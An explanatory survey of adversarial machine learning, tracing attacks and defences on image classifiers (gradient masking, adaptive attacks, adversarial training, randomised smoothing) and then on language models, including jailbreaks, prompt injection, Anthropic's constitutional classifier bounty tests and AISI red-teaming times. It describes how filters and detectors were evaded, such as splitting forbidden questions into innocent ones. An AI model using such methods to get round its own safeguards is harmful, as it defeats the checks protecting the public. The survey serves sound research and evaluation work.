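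Researchers 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle, a target they chose at random. Because colour printing is inaccurate, they designed the pattern to work despite random colour errors, as well as camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times. The classifier recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time.

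This method does not guarantee that a pattern will work under conditions that the attacker left out. A pattern that has to work over a wider range of views also generally needs larger changes, which are easier for people to notice. Athalye and colleagues printed only two objects and had white-box access to the classifier. People who design clothing or vehicle markings to defeat cameras face the same problem, usually without that access.

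### Training on attacks

Adversarial training answers these attacks by including them in the lessons. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} \, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, *f* is the classifier, θ stands for its parameters, *y* is the correct label, and δ is any change within the limit ε. In the inner part, the maximum over δ, the attacker chooses the change that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses the parameters that make this worst loss as low as possible on average. The defender moves first and the attacker responds, which is the worse of the two orders for the spam filter's owner.

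In practice, the developer attacks each image in a training batch with projected gradient descent, adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly, and then repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model. A theorem by John Danskin shows that the gradient at the worst δ is the right direction for improving the worst case. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. With seven attack steps per batch, the developer computes about eight gradients where ordinary training needs one.

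In the linear example, the weights have a combined size of 100, so an attack with ε = 0.03 lowers the score by 3, and a picture of a cat is safe only if it scores above 3. Training can make cat pictures safe by raising their scores or by shrinking the weights on inputs that contribute little.

How well the defence works depends on the attack used in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. But they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that if ε is large, a network trained on one-step attacks learns to recognise the changes that attack makes and has no resistance to an attack with several steps. Their own network, trained on the multi-step attack, resisted that attack and several others.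 Here a better attack clearly produced a better defence, and Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to break their networks.

Resisting attacks also takes a larger network. Some small networks trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every image. Even large networks become less accurate on ordinary pictures after adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right with normal training, but 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares newer defended models with ordinary ones of the same design and still finds a substantial loss. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, its defended models get 50% to 84% of ordinary pictures right, while its undefended reference model gets almost 94%. The defended models get 26% to 64% right under attack. Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests a reason for the loss, since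 a model that stops using fragile features also loses the real information they contain. They add, though, that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on some tasks.

If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model on those examples. Projected gradient descent finds bad changes but can't prove that there are no worse ones. The 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured therefore applies only to the attacks they tried, and a better attack could lower it. Other researchers had already broken many defences that looked good on similar evidence.

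The formula also covers only the changes the developer allowed. The digit network, trained with ε = 0.3, became much less accurate soon after ε exceeded that value. Raising the limit helps only up to a point, because an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews research showing that some altered images fool people too, even at the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

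Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to small changes in the input a useful goal, even though real attackers aren't limited to them, because a model that small changes can fool will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### Proving that no small change works

Randomised smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier and adds random noise to its input. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds different noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change that answer. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

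$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The noise has standard deviation σ on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and about 1.28 when *p* is 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A change of length 1 could move one value across its entire range, or move 100 values by 25 levels each out of 255.

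For the proof, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would be easiest to fool among all those that give 90% of the noisy copies the winning label. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. If the attacker moves the picture a distance *d* towards that boundary, the winning share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the vote can flip. Every other classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least this much of it after the same move, so the guarantee holds for any network, however large or poorly understood.

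For the 1,000-input classifier with σ = 0.5, about 90% of the noisy copies keep a positive score, which gives a radius of 0.63. The smallest equal change to every input that brings the score from 2 to 0 is 0.02. Its length is also 0.63, which confirms the radius. The attack that changed each input by 0.03 has a length of 0.95, which is outside the radius, so the guarantee did not rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

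| Certified radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The defender has to train the underlying classifier on noisy pictures, or it will recognise very few of them.

Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so the defender estimates *p* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture, and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a variant that is almost ten times as fast. Classifying a picture without certifying it needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12%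 of the pictures because the vote was too close.

An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the edge of its radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The classifier will then often decline to answer. This doesn't break the guarantee, which only covers wrong answers, but in some systems a refusal may be all the attacker needs. The guarantee also doesn't make the original answer right, so if the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the defender can still certify "dog".

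Better attacks don't improve this defence, because its training uses none, and they can't break its guarantee within the radius. But the radius is small. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,000 values of an ImageNet photograph, moves each value by less than half a level out of 255. The attacks in *VanillaBench* may move every ImageNet value by four levels, a change of length about 6. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each colour value by half its range makes a change of length about 43. *Position* (2025) warns that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

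## How have the defences of image classifiers fared?

Mądry and colleagues invited others to break their networks, and their CIFAR-10 network held up, which was unusual. Carlini and colleagues list 17 papers from 2016 to early 2019 that overturned claims made for other defences. Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote about half of them. These papers usually give both the accuracy the designers reported and the accuracy left after a better attack, so the contest is unusually easy to follow.

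### Distillation and the first detectors

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot's group proposed defensive distillation, one of the early defences. The developer trains one network on the task, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network's scores for the different labels end up very far apart, which defeats a simple gradient attack.

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "cat" scores 0 and "dog" scores −200. The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The loss and all its slopes are zero, so the attacker can't tell which way to move the pixels.

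Carlini and David Wagner got round this by dividing all the scores by a large constant. Dividing by 100 gives "dog" a score of −2 and a probability of 12%, so the slopes come back. The order of the scores doesn't change, so any picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

Carlini and Wagner then developed an attack that works with the scores directly. If *z* stands for the scores and *y* for the correct label, the attacker tries to raise

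$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

The attacker searches for a change to the image that maximises the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The attack succeeds when this difference is positive. The attacker also subtracts a penalty for the size of the change, and repeats the search with different penalties to find the smallest change that works.

Other designers left the classifier unchanged and tried to detect altered pictures. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten such detectors, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts. A later detector shows why detection is difficult. It added random noise to a picture and checked how far the scores moved. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain that it relied on side effects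 of the usual attacks. An attack that maximises the loss makes the classifier abnormally confident. An attack that looks for the smallest change leaves the picture so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise changes the label.

An attack can avoid both side effects. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attack picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 10% or 17% of the attacks, depending on its settings. When they also averaged over the random noise during the attack, the detector caught none.

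### A defence that hid the gradient

Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly. This explanation led to a defence he helped design, called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of digits. With ten digits, a value of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits but occasionally flips one, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined where a digit flips.

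The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work on such inputs, so they wrote a special attack and used it for adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. But they also reported that adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so his best attack should be at least as strong. The special attack was evidently missing some adversarial examples.

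*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a way to find adversarial examples despite the encoding. The program classifies each picture with the real encoding, but computes the slopes as if each digit rose gradually as the pixel got brighter. The slopes are slightly wrong, but over many rounds they still lead to an adversarial example. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. In the same tests, Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the defence, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find the changes that would fool it.

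Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted white-box attacks, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences depended on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that defeated six of these completely, under the limits the designers had set, and the seventh partly.

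Some defences masked the gradient with randomness. One resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers tested attacks on small sets of these random settings, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all the settings as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random settings, as in the attack that produced the turtle, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

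Only Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it withstood the new attacks. The variant's designers had tested it properly and reported just 16% accuracy at about half the usual limit.

### Thirteen more failures

According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers had tested almost none of the defences in the 2017 study against adaptive attacks. They had tested a third of those in the 2018 study, and by 2020 they were testing nearly all their defences this way. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether the better tests had produced better defences, and they weakened or defeated all thirteen.

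The table shows results from the 2018 and 2020 studies for defences that faced the same test, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels.

| Defence | Attack published | Accuracy designers reported | Accuracy after new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the picture to look more typical | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.2% |
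| Error-correcting codes, which combine many small classifiers | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference, which blends in other pictures, with adversarial training | 2020 | 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, which deletes and restores pixels, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with one detector per class | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Five of the seven defences include adversarial training, which by itself kept between 40% and 50% in these studies. Four of those five ended up below that range, so the additions had cancelled some of the protection from adversarial training. The fifth, Mixup inference, kept 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same network without it.

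Some of the original tests had stopped too early. For one group of networks, the main attacks had run for ten steps, and the reported accuracy was 48% under a smaller limit. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with repeated attempts and a second kind of attack it fell to zero.

Other designers had hidden the gradient on purpose. In k-Winners-Take-All, each network layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the picture makes the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes at 20,000 random points around the picture.

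Asymmetrical adversarial training was much more careful work, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack. In one version, a classifier chooses a label, and that label's detector must then accept the picture. The designers tested this version with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting one detector at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The table shows a second version, which has no separate classifier.

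The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences checked the 2020 study's results and agreed with them. The designers of the thirteenth did not reply. This agreement supports verdicts that might otherwise be in doubt, because the same few people wrote most of these attack papers and Mądry, whose own defence survived, co-wrote the study.

This is hard to call mutual progress. In 2018 the attackers had to invent new techniques, but in 2020 they used only well-known ones, adapted to each defence. The newer defences were no harder to break, except that no single attack worked on all thirteen. An expert had to study each defence separately, and success rates don't measure that work.

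### Rules for testing a defence

Drawing on these failures, Carlini and colleagues advised designers to state a threat model, because otherwise no experiment could disprove the claim that a defence works. They also advised designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883.

The defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if they can replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Adding the same secret numbers to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could find them by subtracting the expected outputs from the ones received. The attacker must also stay within the limits the defence claims to handle. If a designer promises resistance to changes of up to 8 levels, somebody who succeeds with changes of 12 has learned something useful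 but hasn't broken the defence.

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger limit doesn't help the attacker, or he sometimes fails even with no limit at all.

These symptoms are easy to misread. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every value by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture grey. It cited the fall in accuracy as the limit rose as evidence that the defence was not masking the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40% as proof that the attack was broken, and traced the fault to an unstable calculation in the code.

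Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein made basic testing easier with AutoAttack (2020), a set of four attacks that designers can run without choosing any settings. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores every entry with AutoAttack, so a designer cannot get a high score by stopping an attack after ten steps.

AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses. It had been tried on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, and it only partly succeeded against two of them that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject pictures. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. They concluded that no automatic tool could replace an expert's adaptive attack, though they wrote this before AI agents could do some of the expert's work. A RobustBench score is therefore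 an upper estimate of how well a model would withstand a determined attacker.

The attacks clearly improved how designers test defences in only about three years, but the improvement was uneven. *Position*, whose authors include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argued in 2026 that many evaluations still lacked rigour.

### From 46% to 75%

RobustBench makes it possible to compare adversarially trained networks over time. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels.

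| Year | Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 75.28% |

The first figure comes from Mądry's twenty-step attack and the others from the stronger AutoAttack, so the table slightly understates the improvement. The MeanSparse result was still the highest in RobustBench when *VanillaBench* surveyed it in July 2026, although the latest entries on this test dated from 2024.

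Since 2017 an attacker's success rate has fallen from more than half to about a quarter, even though attacks have improved. This looks like mutual progress, though the defenders needed a great deal of computation to achieve it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network on hundreds of millions of small pictures made by an image generator.

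Their experiments help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. They first worked out how large a network and how many pictures to use for a given amount of computing, and found that Wang's network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computing, but with more pictures and a network less than a third of the size, they raised accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Using much more computing raised it to 73.71%. About 0.9 points of their improvement therefore came from using resources better, and 2.1 points from using more of them.

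Other gains came mainly from ideas. Peng and colleagues added 0.4 points by changing the design of Wang's network, and MeanSparse added 1.6 points on a network of the same design and size as Bartoldson's. No such breakdown is available for the 25 points gained between 2017 and 2023, but Bartoldson and colleagues report that larger networks and generated pictures contributed. People who wanted to make pictures built the better image generators, so part of the defence's improvement probably had little to do with attacks.

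Results for smaller networks also suggest that scale mattered. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several methods on the same medium-sized network. Two of them, published in 2025 and 2026, keep only 49.1% and 48.1% accuracy in their hardest tests. Both are add-ons to adversarial training, and other methods may do better at that size, but recent ideas alone don't guarantee accuracy near 75%.

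People can't get every attacked picture right either. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network mislabelled, and on average they labelled about 64% of these correctly. If they had also labelled all the rest correctly, their total would have been about 90%. This is a generous estimate from three people, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than them.

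In 727 of the pictures, the researchers judged that the original object was no longer recognisable. In some of these a different object had appeared, and most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. With the 727 pictures removed, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Part of the apparent gap between people and networks therefore came from a fault in the test, which allows some changes that turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

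Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect training pictures. That is at least a hundred million times what they used, and would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 3,000 years. An extrapolation this far could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it suggests that defenders will need better methods to close the gap.

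### What it did for ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes networks worse at recognising ordinary pictures, as it did Mądry's. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some of this loss may be unavoidable. If adversarial training improved accuracy instead, companies would have a reason to use it even if nobody attacked them.

*VanillaBench* measured the loss for 186 defended models. On the CIFAR-10 test above, the defended models got an average of 87.5% of ordinary pictures right, 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Across all four tests in the survey, only two models beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of these comparisons are approximate, because nobody had published a figure for an undefended network of exactly the same design.

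The most robust network does better than the average and gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network of any design. A company that classifies a million ordinary pictures a day would make about 64,000 mistakes a day with the robust network and 5,000 with the undefended one. It would accept the extra mistakes only if it expected a lot of attacks.

Cihang Xie and colleagues showed that training on adversarial examples can make classifiers better at recognising ordinary pictures. Their method, AdvProp, trains a network on both kinds of picture but keeps separate statistics for each in the layers that rescale the network's internal values. The network can then learn from the adversarial examples without treating them as typical. The aim was accuracy rather than security, so the attack technique improved the classifiers without necessarily producing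 a strong defence.

Adversarial training has also made networks easier to study. A map of the slopes for each pixel tends to look like noise in an ordinary network, but Tsipras and colleagues found that such maps are much easier for people to interpret in adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues used this finding to judge the defence ME-Net. When they removed its processing and attacked the underlying classifier alone, they couldn't get the classifier's accuracy below 10%, and its slopes were easy to interpret. They concluded that training on damaged and restored pictures had made the classifier a little more robust, though the full defence fell far short of its designers' claims.

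### Are tiny changes the right thing to study?

Nearly all these results concern changes too small for people to notice easily. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that such changes are not the threat that matters in practice. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 8 levels of the original.

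Carlini and colleagues accept that the limit is artificial. They doubt a popular example, the altered road sign that confuses a self-driving car, because few people would make money from it. But they still consider resistance to small changes necessary, since a model without it would almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. An exact limit also lets researchers compare defences, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a changed picture is still useful to the attacker.

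They also give a reason that doesn't depend on attackers. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it quickly. If a strong search finds no failure, the designer has some evidence that random situations won't cause one.

The argument that the test is necessary is strongest when the attacker controls every pixel, as when he uploads the file himself. Someone standing in front of a camera can't make most of the changes that AutoAttack uses, so a network that fails the test might still be fairly hard to fool in the street. The printed turtle shows that a designer shouldn't rely on that difficulty.

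Passing the test also doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds of attack. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against changes measured in another way. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still has this weakness in 2026. The rise from 46% to 75% is real progress on a clearly defined problem, but it doesn't show how often a large printed pattern will fool a commercial camera.

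## Has the pattern repeated with language models?

Many researchers who worked on image classifiers have moved on to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and writes more text, one token at a time. Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against the user's intent.

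In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that this research is not making progress. They think language models have made attacks and defences harder to define, carry out and evaluate. They make the argument for six research areas, including data poisoning, but jailbreaks are the clearest example.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to study

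Success is harder to measure for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds if the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of that. Early researchers searched the answers for certain phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge, but these judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. If a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence gets a nearly perfect score, because the filter blocks the answers that the judge would have recognised as harmful and both miss the rest. People aren't reliable judges either, since most can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

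There is also no natural limit on the input. With pictures, the limit of 8 levels stopped an attacker from replacing the cat with a dog, which would have made "dog" the right answer. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed, so researchers let the attacker type anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. Without a limit, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful text from the model, but only text the user already had.

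Gradients are less useful to attackers with text than with images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with a different one, and the gradient at the old word may be a poor guide to the effect of the new one. According to *Position*, the best attacks on language models therefore often come from people, whereas programs easily outdo people at attacking image classifiers. This is bad for defenders too, because adversarial training depends on a fast automatic attack. Without one, developers mostly train their models on jailbreaks they already know about.

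Many leading models are also closed, and their developers update them without announcing it. If a jailbreak worked in May and fails in June, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the model, added a filter or blocked that one prompt. They also can't try new attacks on the May version, because only the company still has it. Outsiders therefore can't run the test of old and new attacks against old and new defences, though the company can.

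### Four replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have finally turned to real security. Small changes to pictures were always a simplification. Researchers could have simplified jailbreaks too, for instance by letting the attacker add only a few words to a fixed request, but they mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues agree that exposing a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. But to understand why models fail, they would rather study the simplified problems. They see little hope of solving the general problem if researchers can't solve the simplified ones.

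Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to defend against than altered pictures, because a language model only has to avoid certain answers, while an image classifier has to label some pictures "cat" and not others. But a user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, so it is hard to define what the model must never output, let alone check that it never does. Researchers have also tried to detect forbidden answers from the model's internal activity and block them. Similar detectors for altered pictures failed against later attacks, and some of the new ones have failed too.

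A third view is that a model doesn't have to be robust if its developer surrounds it with enough filters and monitors and keeps the details secret. *Position* concedes that this has clearly protected users, but objects that outsiders can't properly test a system that is both complicated and secret, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches elsewhere in computing.

The most direct reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and his co-authors accept that this may be true of typical attacks. But they say the worst case has barely improved, since attackers can still get harmful answers from most models, and that poor tests make improvement hard to judge. This worst-case standard is stricter than the one for mutual progress, which requires attacks to become harder but not impossible.

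Good evidence supports their pessimism about published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed against adaptive attackers. Most of the defences had let almost no attacks through in their designers' own tests, but against most of them, the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time. The thirteen image defences of 2020 failed in much the same way, but most of their designers had at least tried adaptive attacks, whereas many designers of the newer defences had tested them only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

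However, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so their results don't show whether any of the defences made attacks more difficult. Companies and government testers have measured this difficulty for some commercial models.

### Paying people to break a filter

Two of the people who wrote *Position* work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has also published some of the most detailed evidence that attacks are getting harder.

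Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed two classifiers around a Claude model. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model write examples of each. They then had these translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they can add it to the list and generate more examples.

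They aimed to stop *universal* jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, so a reliable method is much more useful than one lucky answer.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, but the estimate relies partly on their own reports, and the true figure could be between 3,242 and 7,417.

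None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best participant got only six answers from all his reports combined. If each step of a process independently had a 60% chance of a full answer, he would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can look up some of them elsewhere, but this shows why the researchers cared so much about universal jailbreaks.

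The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. With better training and less strict settings, the researchers reduced this to about 1.7% for the same list of topics. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those jailbreaks included some designed to get past classifiers, but nobody could revise them after seeing how this system responded.

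In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on this in a week. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight of the contest's questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic did not correct weaknesses in the classifiers as they appeared.

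### The next version of the filter

After further tests, Anthropic's researchers found two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers. Both worked because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the question checker with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. They found that it worked well enough alone but took 50% more computing power to run than the earlier pair.

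They reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute reads everything and sends only suspicious conversations to one that uses more. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the model already produces as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

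The table compares the four systems. A serious success is a single strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious successes | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
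| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The extra computing needed has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The fall in successful attacks is less certain. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious successes on average. If successes come independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none, so luck could explain the difference between the first and last rows. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests.

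Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious success took 30 hours to find and didn't produce detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Four strategies had produced answers to all the questions on the earlier pair, taking an average of 27 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues add that expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

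A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers, its score fell to 32% and 49%. The gap suggests that attackers could find other attacks that lower the score less.

This looks more like mutual progress than most of the history of image defences does. The defence came to need much less computation to run without refusing more ordinary queries, and successful attacks probably became rarer. Attacks also clearly led to at least one improvement, since the researchers designed the exchange classifier in response to attacks that had beaten its predecessor. The main reservation is that nearly all these numbers come from the company that sells the model.

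### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that were both supposed to refuse requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

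The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from only one pair of systems, in one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of AISI, gives times of about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models, which anyone can download, 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies they have already downloaded.

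AISI also checked whether greater capability alone makes models harder to break. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Image classifiers gained a good deal of robustness from scale, but the safeguards AISI tested seem to have improved because companies worked on them specifically.

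More recent results are mixed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

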